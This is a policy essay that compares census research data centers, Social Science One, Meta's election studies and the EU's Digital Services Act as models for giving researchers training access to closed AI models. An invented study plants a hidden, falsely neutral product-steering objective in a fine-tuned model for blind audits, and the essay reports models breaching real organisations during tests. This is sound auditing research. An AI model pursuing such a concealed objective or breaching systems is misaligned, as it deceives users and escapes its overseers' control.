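# Research data centers and platform data access as precedents for training access to closed AI models

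## Three access regimes and what researchers want from closed AI models

Much research needs material that one organisation holds and has reasons not to publish. Statistical agencies hold the census returns of identifiable people and firms, social media companies hold logs of what their users saw and shared, and AI developers hold the weights of their models, the learned numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Each organisation is the provider for outsiders who want to study its material, and usually only the provider can grant access.

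The same material can do harm if misused. Microdata, meaning records about individual people, households or firms, can expose someone's income or illness. Facebook's user data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The law professor Agustina Del Campo writes in a February 2026 policy brief on Europe's data-access rules that companies then restricted the interfaces outsiders had used to collect data, which were arguably the only way to get it in real time. Someone allowed to train an AI model could remove the developer's safeguards or teach it something dangerous. So providers want to control access, often for good reasons. But they also have a stake in what outsiders find, and a researcher who is refused access usually can't tell whether the provider is being cautious or protecting itself.

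A closed model is an AI model whose weights the developer does not release. Researchers can send it prompts, as any customer can. Training access also gives outsiders permission and the technical means to fine-tune or otherwise train the model for research. Fine-tuning changes an existing model's behaviour by training it further on new examples. Anyone designing training access has to decide who gets it, what they may do with it and what they may take away. Three older arrangements have had to settle the same questions for access to data.

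### The three regimes

American research data centers, secure facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential microdata, have the longest record. The Census Bureau opened its first in Boston in 1994, and the network is now called the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC). *Census Bureau Opens 20th Research Data Center in Wisconsin* (Downs, 2015) announced the twentieth site, and the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* counted 37 by February 2026. Most are on college campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. The data come from censuses and surveys of businesses and households, linked records of employers and employees, and the administrative files of federal and state agencies. Seven federal partners also provide data directly through the network, according to the Census Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*. Federal law directs agencies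 to expand access to their data while protecting them from inappropriate use, and it requires the statistical agencies to run a standard application process (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Statistical System*, 2024).

Social Science One, founded in 2018, relied instead on an agreement with a company, Facebook, which supplied the data. Academics ran it as an intermediary, a body between provider and researcher that selects projects, settles disputes or operates the access. Its founders, King and Persily, reported in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that Facebook had kept its promises to let them approve researchers without its involvement and to let researchers publish findings without its approval. The main product was a dataset on 38 million web addresses that people had shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times between January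 2017 and July 2019, with aggregate figures on the kinds of users who viewed, shared or reacted to each link. The founders had expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty.

The European Union made access a legal duty. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, binds designated services, which are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has placed under the Act's strictest duties. It gives researchers two routes to data for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Public-data access, under Article 40(12), covers what is visible on a service's interface. Researchers apply directly to the provider, and non-profit organisations can qualify. Non-public data access, under Article 40(4), covers internal data, but applicants must be affiliated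 with a research institution and vetted by a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator. If the coordinator in the provider's country of establishment approves, it sends the provider a reasoned request, a formal demand to give the researcher specified data. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), coordinators have 80 working days to issue that request or explain why they can't, and they may extend the period if they give reasons.

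Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050, the delegated act, sets the procedure for this second route. It has been in force only since 29 October 2025, so there is still little evidence on it. One of Del Campo's criticisms, already relevant to designers of access schemes, is that applicants must describe the data they want in detail although they can see little of what a platform holds. The official remedy is that each provider should publish a catalogue of available data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency adds that the catalogue need not be exhaustive and does not limit what researchers may request. The freedom to request unlisted data mainly helps researchers who already suspect that something is missing from the catalogue.

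| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | The Census Bureau opens its first research data center, in Boston |
| 2015 | The US network reaches 20 sites |
| 2018 | Social Science One begins its partnership with Facebook |
| 2019 | The US Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act becomes law and mandates a standard application process |
| 2020 | Social Science One and Facebook release the dataset on shared web addresses |
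| 2022 | The EU adopts the Digital Services Act |
| 29 October 2025 | The delegated act enters into force and applications for non-public data open |
| February 2026 | The US network stands at 37 sites |

### The Five Safes

People who manage access to restricted data often organise their decisions around the Five Safes checklist: safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* does not use the label, but the Bureau's rules fit the checklist closely.

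Under "safe projects", the Bureau prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses of its restricted data, and every proposal must promise some benefit to the Bureau's own programmes. Under "safe people", it requires outside researchers to obtain a clearance called Special Sworn Status. Applicants undergo a background investigation and fingerprinting, then take a lifelong oath of confidentiality, with legal penalties for breaking it. Under "safe settings", researchers new to the network must work inside the secure facility, without mobile phones or internet, although the Bureau later allows remote access for some projects.

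Safe data means limiting or altering the material before a researcher sees it, and Facebook offers the clearer example. The company concluded that it could legally release the web-address dataset only with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that results reveal provably little about any one person or action. Safe outputs means preventing research results from revealing confidential information when they leave. Agencies do this through rules and reviews known as disclosure control. At the FSRDCs, a researcher may not mention even a sample size outside the facility until reviewers have cleared it. Reviewers can approve regression coefficients, but never information about a particular household.

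The five partly substitute for one another. FSRDC researchers can work with detailed confidential records because the room and the output review are strict. King and Persily thought that aggregating the Facebook data, vetting the researchers and auditing every analysis would protect users well enough without adding noise. They lost that argument after more than a year of discussion, and they concede that the noise makes most conclusions less certain and may make some valid questions about small groups impossible to answer. At least as they saw their own case, tightening the wrong one of the five can prevent a lot of research while adding little safety.

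When the checklist is applied to an AI model, "data" means the model itself plus whatever control over its training the developer gives the researcher. "Outputs" also include any new model the researcher makes, a kind of output that a census facility doesn't have to deal with.

### What fine-tuning a closed model involves

Several developers have sold fine-tuning as a commercial service. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer prepares a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500), uploads it and picks a base model. The customer can adjust the number of passes that training makes over the file, the scale of each learning step, and the size of the adapter, which affects how many parameters the training can change. Google suggests leaving all three settings alone on a first attempt. It then runs the job on its own machines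 and gives the customer an endpoint, an address to which software can send prompts for the tuned model to answer. The customer can also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the model from partway through training, each with its own endpoint. The customer can use the tuned model but does not receive a copy of its weights.

Fine-tuning methods use different training signals. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples with fixed correct answers. In preference tuning, which Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes, each example contains a prompt and two responses, with the better one labelled, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind more often. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, needs no example answers. The customer writes a grader, a program that scores each response the model tries, and training makes high-scoring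 responses more likely. The difference matters for safety research because a researcher who wants to give a model a hidden goal can either write examples of the resulting behaviour or reward success at the goal and see what behaviour emerges. Rewarding success is probably closer to how a developer might accidentally instil a bad objective.

### What the developers offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it closed the platform to organisations that had never used it. In July it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Tuned models last only as long as their base model. By November 2026 OpenAI's *Deprecations* list scheduled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to shut down on 14 January 2027 along with their fine-tuned versions, so a researcher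 who tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day would have about a week to study the result. An earlier edition of the list gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini. OpenAI could still arrange training privately with partners it chooses, but an outsider without such an arrangement cannot fine-tune its models.

Google has gone the other way, adding fine-tuning for some of its newer models after a delay. In April 2026, a customer who ran a business on tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down that June, asked on Google's developer forum when supervised fine-tuning would be available for Gemini 3.x models. The customer wrote that it was not yet available for any of them. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* now lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in September Google Cloud added a console in preview where customers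 can write reward functions and test them before a run. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google also made four of the newer Gemini 4 models generally available in October and November, but the announcements cover context lengths, pricing and file formats and don't mention tuning.

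Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has offered fine-tuning through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform for AI models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced it for what was then Anthropic's most compact model, and called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. The intended users were businesses. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* quotes Thomson Reuters on adding its industry expertise to the model. An Anthropic tutorial now uses Claude Haiku 4.5 in its sample code, which may mean that a later small model can also be tuned, but sample code is weak evidence of what customers can order.

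Developers already vet outsiders for special access to their models. Google's Fairwind Program limits versions of its Gemini 4 models for defensive cybersecurity to approved users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some default restrictions on Claude for verified organisations, according to Google Cloud, which began hosting the scheme in September 2026. Both programmes let approved users do more with a finished model, but by Google's description neither includes training one. They still show that developers will screen applicants by identity and purpose when they see a reason to, which is roughly what the first two of the Five Safes require.

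### What is missing for research

Commercial fine-tuning already provides part of what a safety researcher might want. A researcher can buy twenty supervised runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash like any other customer, if Google's terms allow the behaviour they want to train into the model. For some studies that may be enough, and a special access programme would only add paperwork.

Customer fine-tuning also falls short of what researchers need in other ways. The newest models tend to be the ones that outsiders cannot tune, and results from a smaller or older model may not carry over to them. Model retirements make replication difficult because a second team can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs. A customer who controls three settings and sees a handful of training metrics also knows little about what happened inside the model. Access itself depends on the company's product decisions.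 OpenAI gave customers eight months' notice that new training would end, which may be reasonable for a business planning a migration but is short for a doctoral project that can run for years.

Researchers were asking for more than the commercial interfaces well before OpenAI's withdrawal. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what kinds of access outside research requires and how a dedicated research interface could provide them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to commit to protecting good-faith testing, which researchers feared would lead to account suspensions or legal action. An open letter accompanying the proposal urged AI companies not to repeat social media platforms' treatment of researchers. King and Persily had already asked the European Commission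 and the US Federal Trade Commission to create safe harbors for research on social media data. They reasoned that a company that had just paid a five-billion-dollar fine would keep reading privacy law strictly until a regulator told it that sharing was allowed.

Neither AI proposal includes anything like a census facility, where researchers are sworn in and their outputs are reviewed. Protection from suspension helps researchers who already have an interface to use, but not those who want to train a model that its developer won't let outsiders train.

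### An invented study

A hypothetical study makes the design choices easier to compare. A professor, a doctoral student who lives abroad and a researcher at a nonprofit want to test whether audits of AI models work. They plan 20 fine-tuning runs on a closed model to plant an objective, such as steering users toward one company's products while appearing neutral. Auditors who don't know what the team planted then examine the tuned models, and the team counts how often the auditors find the objective.

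The study needs training access so that the team can put the objective into the model itself. Detection rates mean little unless someone knows the right answer, and prompting a finished model wouldn't give the team that knowledge. The three want to publish their results, including the failures, but don't want to publish or keep the weights. Although the request looks modest, it involves deliberately making a model worse, one member works from another country, another has no university post, and the findings could embarrass the developer whose permission they need.

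## Voluntary programmes and legal duties: which access lasts

Researchers need access for as long as their study takes, so whoever designs an access programme must first decide what, if anything, obliges the provider to keep it open. A company may offer access voluntarily and withdraw it when its plans change, or a legislature may make access a legal duty. Events since 2023 only partly support the natural expectation that access required by law lasts longer. Social media companies closed research tools they had offered voluntarily, but two US agencies with statutory duties also stopped taking applications from researchers. Both agencies had lost a large share of their staff.

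| Access | Basis | Interruption | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's free research interface | Voluntary | Twitter withdrew it in 2023 | Ended |
| CrowdTangle | Voluntary | Meta closed it in 2024 | Meta offers the Meta Content Library instead |
| Restricted US education data | Statutory | The agency stopped taking applications in February 2025 | In August 2026 the government decided to resume at some future point |
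| US tax agency's joint research programme | Statutory | The agency postponed its 2025 round | New round in September 2026, with data access from 2027 |
| OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning | Voluntary | OpenAI began closing it in May 2026 | New training ends on 6 January 2027 |
| External cyber evaluations at Anthropic | Voluntary | Anthropic halted them on 23 July 2026 | Anthropic has resumed them |

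### Tools that platforms closed

Much research on social media used to rely on interfaces that companies provided voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, so researchers kept some access to its platforms. But researchers who have built their methods around an old tool have to spend time adapting to its replacement, and the company decides which features to keep.

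Companies may restrict data for reasons that have little to do with academic research. The Cambridge Analytica affair led to an earlier round of restrictions. More recently, platforms have wanted to stop rival AI developers from training on their data without permission, according to Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Their claim is about the industry as a whole and may not explain what Twitter or Meta did in these two cases. But it suggests that a voluntary programme can end even if no one at the company objects to the research, because academics who share a channel with commercial users lose it when the company shuts those users out.

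A British taskforce on access to social media data concluded in September 2026 that such withdrawals had made it harder to investigate online harms and to check whether measures against them work (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026). Boutopoulou, lead author of the taskforce's report, gives the example of Meta, which has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement. The British government expects similar protections for UK users. Outsiders will need data to find out whether the limits help teenagers, and Meta holds most of it.

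Social Science One's dataset on shared web addresses raises a different problem, because it was a release rather than a live feed. The 2020 version ended with July 2019, so anyone studying later events needed Facebook to release more data. AI models go out of date faster than such a dataset, so a programme that gives outsiders access to a single model could meet all its commitments and still be of little use two years later.

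American researchers had little to invoke against any of this. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators have reintroduced, is still a bill.

### What US law requires of statistical agencies

Researchers who use confidential government data are in a stronger legal position. Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau, provides for the Special Sworn Status that outside researchers need at the FSRDCs. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) of 2002 allows statistical agencies more generally to share confidential data with outside "agents", who may use it only for statistical work under the agency's supervision. Agents who wilfully disclose the data face the same penalties as agency employees. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 expanded CIPSEA and required a standard application process.

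Young (2022), as director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, set out the standard application process in *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*. Sixteen agencies and units must use the same form, criteria and time limits, and must let rejected applicants appeal. However, Young added that her memorandum neither created nor changed any requirement to accept applications for particular data. The process therefore applies only once an agency takes an application, and researchers cannot use the appeal if the agency takes none.

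By June 2026 this gap had practical consequences. Researchers apply through a portal that belongs to the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) opens with notices that the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) was neither accepting new applications nor reviewing old ones, and that the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had postponed its Joint Statistical Research Program. The guide also lists twelve weeks as the time an agency typically has to decide on a request for its data.

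### How access to education data stopped

NCES licenses approved researchers to use records that can identify individual students. Some researchers receive the data on a disc and work on an offline computer in a secure room, while others log in to a remote platform. Before either group shares a result, agency staff check that it reveals nothing about any individual student. Each of these steps requires work by agency staff.

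On 10 February 2025 the agency told remote users that it would end their access on 1 June, citing "budgetary and programmatic considerations". Four days later it warned that reduced resources might delay its checks on results. That month it also stopped taking applications and put pending ones on hold. This chronology comes from the *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) by Public Citizen, an advocacy organisation whose lawyers represent two research groups suing the Department of Education, to which NCES belongs. In March the department announced that it was cutting nearly half its staff, and only three employees remained at NCES (Education Week, 2025).

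In July The Hechinger Report found that nobody remained at the department to review papers for accidental disclosure, so researchers who already had data could finish an analysis but could not present or publish it. One of the two plaintiffs, the Institute for Higher Education Policy (IHEP), waited more than five months for reviews that used to take five to ten business days, according to IHEP (2025).

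Department officials have given different accounts of what triggered the halt on applications. One dated it to shortly after 10 February, when the department cancelled a batch of contracts. Matthew Soldner, the acting head of NCES's parent institute, testified that the layoffs caused it, not the loss of a contractor. Public Citizen's *Combined Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes both accounts; it is an advocate's brief but quotes the department's own witnesses. On either account, the halt resulted from lost capacity. According to Public Citizen, the department has not suggested that any confidentiality rule blocked access for the three professors whose cases the brief describes.

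A lack of appropriated money does not explain this, because Congress appropriated $793 million for the parent institute in 2024 and continued funding at that level for 2025, as Public Citizen sets out in the complaint. An appropriation protects a research service only if the people in charge spend it on running the service.

A right of access also depends on somebody collecting the data. One of the three professors, Rebecca Callahan, wants records from a study of high school students that the department cancelled. She would need the department to resume the study as well as reopen applications. The Pell Institute reports in *NCES One Year Later* that NCES has since hired back about a dozen people, but that most of the cancelled sample surveys have not returned. By August 2026 the agency was still too unstable to adapt to changing needs, according to a study that Sparks covered in *Education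 Data Collection Has Cratered Under Trump. Can It Be Rebuilt?* (2026).

### What the lawsuit achieved

The statute did give researchers grounds to sue. After the two groups sued in April 2025, the department dropped its plan to end remote access, reinstated a large study of student finances and worked through IHEP's overdue reviews. IHEP presents these as results of its efforts. The timing is consistent with that, but IHEP, as a plaintiff, has an interest in claiming credit, and the department may have had other reasons.

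The court moved slowly. The judge refused an early request for a preliminary injunction because he thought the claims as first drafted were unlikely to succeed, according to Public Citizen's *Association for Education Finance and Policy v. McMahon*. In February 2026 he allowed a revised version of the case to proceed, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Education Department Fails to Escape Suit Over Research Cuts* (2026). In August the department decided to eventually resume taking applications. By 1 September it had processed none for about eighteen months, and the application that Professor Kirsten Slungaard Mumma submitted in December 2024 was still on file.

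The two sides disagree about what the education statute requires. The department argues that the law sets no deadline for processing an application and entitles no applicant to a licence. It also says it has denied nobody, since pending applications remain in the queue. The researchers reply that under the statute the data "shall be made available to the public", subject to confidentiality rules. They argue that the department may set conditions for access but may not withhold access from everyone who might meet them. If nobody is processing the queue, applicants will find it hard to distinguish the delay from a refusal. A court could still find that Congress left the timing to the department.

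Drafters of an access duty for AI models can avoid that argument by including a deadline and an obligation to accept applications. The EU's delegated act includes such a deadline, which gives coordinators 80 working days. Coordinators may still lack the staff to meet it, but it sets the date from which a researcher can complain.

### The tax programme and the wider network

The IRS interrupted its research programme for a shorter time. The programme has let outside researchers work with tax records since 2012, and federal guidelines require the agency to invite new proposals every year, according to Tax Policy Center's *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration*. But the agency postponed the 2025 round and promised to look again "once appropriate staffing levels are established" (IRS, *2025 Joint Statistical Research Program application window postponed*).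 Its workforce had fallen by about a quarter in a year, from 102,113 to 75,702, according to official figures reported by Fortune (2025).

The programme has since resumed. The IRS's *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program Call for Proposals* (2026) invited applications throughout September 2026, with final selections due on 4 January 2027. Researchers who had hoped to apply in 2025 will therefore see no data before 2027. One selection criterion is whether the agency has the staff and technology a project needs, so a good proposal can fail for reasons outside the applicants' control.

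Neither interruption closed the FSRDCs. The IRS told researchers that its postponement did not affect requests for tax information through the centers, and NSF does not list NCES among the agencies that supply data to them. The network is probably resilient partly because several agencies supply the data and many institutions host the rooms, so layoffs at one supplier leave the rest running. Layoffs at the Census Bureau could affect every center, because the bureau operates them all.

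The network also shares the weaknesses of federal funding. According to Minnesota Compass, a government shutdown stopped federal data collection and dissemination for 43 days from 1 October 2025. The American Statistical Association notes that eight statistical agencies have lost at least 18% of their purchasing power since the 2009 fiscal year, and that the administration proposed further reductions for most of them in 2027. Preparations for the 2030 census are the main exception. This kind of decline is easier to miss than a closure, because an agency can keep its application page open for years while it has less and less to offer applicants.

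### Article 40 under political pressure

Article 40 of the DSA places the duty to provide access on companies instead of government agencies. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the end of researchers' dependence on platforms' goodwill or on personal relationships. A platform that refuses a valid request now breaks the law, and the Commission can fine it, as it has fined X.

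The duty covers access to data and leaves the choice of tools largely to the company. Meta, for example, closed CrowdTangle two years after the EU adopted the Act. A public body still has to process requests for non-public data. Seiling and colleagues point out that most of this work falls to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the largest platforms, including Meta, X, TikTok and Google, have their European base in Ireland. Given the American experience, that regulator's staffing looks like a weakness. If the regulator lost its specialists, most non-public data requests in the EU could stall even if every platform were willing to comply.

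Researchers also need resources to use a right of access. Pierri and colleagues, who took part in a pilot programme for Article 40, report that scientists need data to win a grant but need a grant to get through the long process of obtaining data. At the end of 2025 they saw no dedicated funding that would solve this problem. Even a well-drafted right may in practice benefit mainly established groups that have the resources to wait.

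The Act also faces pressure from the United States, where most of these companies are based. Pierri and colleagues report social media campaigns, some by the platforms' owners, that present the Act as censorship or threaten tariffs as leverage in trade deals. These campaigns have reached tens of millions of people. Pierri and colleagues also see the platforms aligning themselves with an American government that has cut funding for research on related topics. As researchers who want the data, Pierri and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, but the threats they describe were made in public.

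So far the pressure has not stopped the law. The Commission adopted the delegated act on 2 July 2025, shortly before the 1 August deadline in its trade negotiations with the US, and the act entered into force that October. This is some evidence that a legal duty can withstand a threat that might well have ended a voluntary scheme. It is weaker evidence about the years ahead, because the Commission could yield without repealing the regulation, which would take a long public process. It could enforce the rule slowly, and outsiders would find that hard to distinguish from ordinary delay.

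So far, Britain has only a legal basis for giving researchers access to online safety data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a framework for that access, and the taskforce has proposed an independent statutory intermediary. Boutopoulou acknowledges that the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design are still undecided. She recommends developing other routes alongside it, such as collecting public posts directly and asking users to donate their own data. These also give researchers a fallback if one route closes.

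### What AI developers have promised

Training access to closed models depends on what developers choose to offer, apart from anything Article 40 may require of ChatGPT. Outside evaluation of new models also depends largely on the companies' consent.

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, a week before it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It has since resumed them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the halt from the company's perspective. Stopping may well have been the right decision. A developer has to be able to stop a test at once if it could lead to a break-in at another company, and a sensible access law would allow for that. But evaluators lose time whatever the reason for a halt, and the company being evaluated decides when to resume.

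In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These commitments could be valuable because an evaluator inside the company may see things that a customer can't. But both are voluntary, and admitting evaluators is different from letting academics train models. It would be easier to judge how long either arrangement will last if the companies named a minimum term and said who pays the evaluators.

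Interruptions to access have so far affected newcomers more than existing users. OpenAI shut newcomers out of fine-tuning before it shut out existing customers. The US education agency ended up keeping its remote users while new applicants waited. Providers seem to find it easier to turn away newcomers than to cut off people in the middle of their work. This helps current users, but it falls hardest on doctoral students and on anyone who wants to check an earlier team's result.

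Until a legislature acts, a contract is probably the best substitute for a statute. A developer could promise each approved project a fixed period of access to a named model, with a deadline for reviewing results. It could keep the right to pause access for safety if it gives a reason and a date for the next decision, so that a pause does not run "until further notice" as the one at NCES did. It could also pay the running costs in advance to an outside body, which would protect the service from the next round of budget cuts. The weakness of contracts is that somebody has to enforce them. Pierri and colleagues observe that platforms have large legal teams while those at universities are small and fragmented, and the same must be true of a university facing a major AI developer. Still, a breach of contract would be public and specific, so a company that cares about its reputation with researchers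 has some reason to avoid one.

*Illustration.* The professor, the doctoral student and the nonprofit researcher might finish their 20 fine-tuning runs within weeks, but the blind audits come afterwards, and reviewers may then ask for more runs. If they rely on a commercial service, the developer could retire the base model before the audits are done. So they ask for a written commitment that covers the runs, the audits and one repetition. They also want it to include a deadline for any review of their paper and a rule for pauses. The student asks for the longest notice period because she or he has the least time to spare. As a fallback, they prepare the same experiment on a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody could withdraw it from their own machines. They would learn less about the closed model that way.

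## Choosing who decides between provider and researcher

Even a firm promise of access does not settle who picks the projects or who judges whether a provider's objection is genuine. A provider that makes both decisions can favour the studies least likely to embarrass it, but few companies would open their systems if researchers made both decisions. Most designs therefore put an intermediary between the two sides.

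An intermediary can select projects, settle disputes and run the computers. It can also inspect confidential material for people who aren't allowed to see it and tell them whether the data are what the provider claims. These jobs can be split among several bodies, and they require different strengths, such as engineering skill to run a secure server and legal authority to overrule a company's reading of privacy law.

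### Social Science One's two groups

King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, start from the problem that companies won't let any one researcher both see all their data and internal workings and publish without approval. Employees and consultants get full access, while outside academics can publish freely. King and Persily propose giving full access to one group of academics and the freedom to publish without approval to another.

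One group is a commission of senior scholars. Its core members sign confidentiality agreements and may ask the company about any data, system or policy that bears on the research topic. In return, they agree not to publish from what they see without the company's approval, and they can't apply for the programme's grants. The other group is ordinary researchers, who apply in an open competition. Peer reviewers assess their proposals, but the commission makes the final choice because it may know things the reviewers don't, such as a secret lawsuit that would lead the company to block a project halfway through. Successful applicants receive data and can publish without asking the company.

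The commission can also vouch for data that other academics can't check. If the company withholds something the commission needs, the commission must say so publicly, with or without the company's permission. King and Persily gave the commission no other way to penalize the company.

Facebook kept a good deal of control. It chose the two co-chairs jointly with the funders, and the general topic needed its approval. It could step in if a project would breach its legal obligations, interfere with litigation, violate privacy or damage its competitive position. King and Persily argue that no firm would share data without these rights, or could legally do so. They are probably right about voluntary programmes, but "legal obligations" is a broad category, and the company's own lawyers decide first what falls into it.

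The founders did more to keep the funding independent. Facebook paid for none of the research. Eight foundations with different political leanings, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pooled their grants so that none could be the only funder of a study.

### From Cambridge Analytica to the 2020 release

The partnership grew out of a scandal that broke in March 2018. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had built a Facebook app that collected data from people who took a personality quiz and from their Facebook friends. He passed the data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, although his developer's agreement with Facebook barred him from selling them. King and Persily also call this a scandal for academia, because an academic committed the breach. They worked out their model within days, and King (2018) dates the first version of the paper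 to 9 April.

By July 2018 the programme was taking proposals. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, handled the grants and organised the peer review. Facebook's description of the topic covered only the company's effect on "upcoming elections", so it left out the American election and the Brexit referendum of 2016, which had done most to create the demand for such research. Facebook's *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (April 2019) reported that the company had spent several months building a secure system for sharing data.

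The full data did not arrive. In the meantime, Facebook supplied a reduced dataset of about 32 million links, which Social Science One announced as a step forward. The dataset included how often people had shared each link publicly but contained nothing on links that users shared privately with friends.

King and Persily say the greatest barrier was Facebook's reading of two legal constraints: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's privacy law, and a consent decree with the US Federal Trade Commission. Facebook sometimes argued that these prevented research on individual-level data even after names and other identifiers were removed. King and Persily disagreed, and AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, also concluded in a later study that the GDPR need not prevent meaningful access. Neither opinion could settle the matter, because Facebook would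 pay the fine if the academics were wrong. The project was also delayed because groups within the company disagreed and dozens of employees had to build systems that Facebook had lacked when it made the promise.

In August 2019 the funders recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the full dataset by 30 September. The programme had approved 83 scholars, who had received only part of the data they expected, and some of them could not do their research at all. The Social Science Research Council immediately stopped reviewing proposals but promised to pay existing grants in full. In a joint reply, Social Science One and Facebook thanked the funders for their "initial support" and said they would carry on.

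Facebook missed the deadline. On 11 December the European advisers of Social Science One, together with King and Persily, publicly protested that the situation was "untenable". By then the funders had begun to withdraw. The signatories wanted two things within the first half of 2020: a written account from the platforms of any legal barriers they claimed, and official guidance from European authorities on what companies may share. Facebook released the dataset of 38 million addresses in February 2020, with the added noise its lawyers had wanted.

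### Why the commission could not enforce the promise

The commission did protect the researchers' independence, since Facebook kept its promises on selection and publication. But although the commission could approve a project, it could not order Facebook to hand over the data or obtain a ruling on the privacy argument. Delay also did the company little harm.

That left publicity and the funders' threat to leave. The threat was weak because ending the programme would have hurt the 83 scholars more than Facebook, which was spending staff time on a service it did not need. Publicity may have worked better. Facebook released the data about two months after the protest, but it had been preparing the data for much longer, so the timing is weak evidence that publicity led to the release.

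King and Persily had designed the leading voluntary model, but they concluded that voluntary sharing wasn't enough. When they announced the release, they urged the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to require companies to share privacy-protected data with academics.

Not every provider needs a commission. *Alternatives to Social Science One* (Levi and Rajala, 2020) considers a commission reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but possibly unsuitable for other kinds of data. An AI developer could likewise let researchers tune an older, small model on ordinary commercial terms and reserve an elaborate selection process for riskier requests.

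### An observer without a vote

Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried a different arrangement for studies of the 2020 US election. Outside academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker worked with Meta's researchers. They changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram, or studied what happened when people left the platforms for a while, and surveyed the participants. Meta covered the costs of the studies, but the academics took no money from it and controlled the research design and the interpretation of the results. However, they did not handle raw user data. Meta employees analysed it, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, an account by CITAP, a research centre that had a member on the team.

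The Meta 2020 election project had no commission. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed it as an independent rapporteur, and he described the work to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He sat in on 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the outside academic team, and had access to emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. He could publish his opinion of the process but had no authority to change it.

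Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for later ones. The academics had "independence by permission". Meta could refuse a study on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the researchers test whether new features of their own design might reduce polarisation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims "full operational and intellectual independence" for the academics. The claim has some support. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and several of the researchers said that Meta provided virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research.

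But researchers can only request data they know about. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Meta declined one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, then explained that a different kind of network data existed for another of the project's papers. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

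Wagner was also unsure what to make of the order in which the papers appeared. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, which they had told him were the least likely to show large effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse, so the advice had an innocent explanation. The public knows about both episodes largely because an outsider was in the meetings. That is a benefit of having an observer, but Wagner could not reopen a data request or change the order of publication.

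Nor could he make Meta repeat the exercise. No such partnership existed for the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press.

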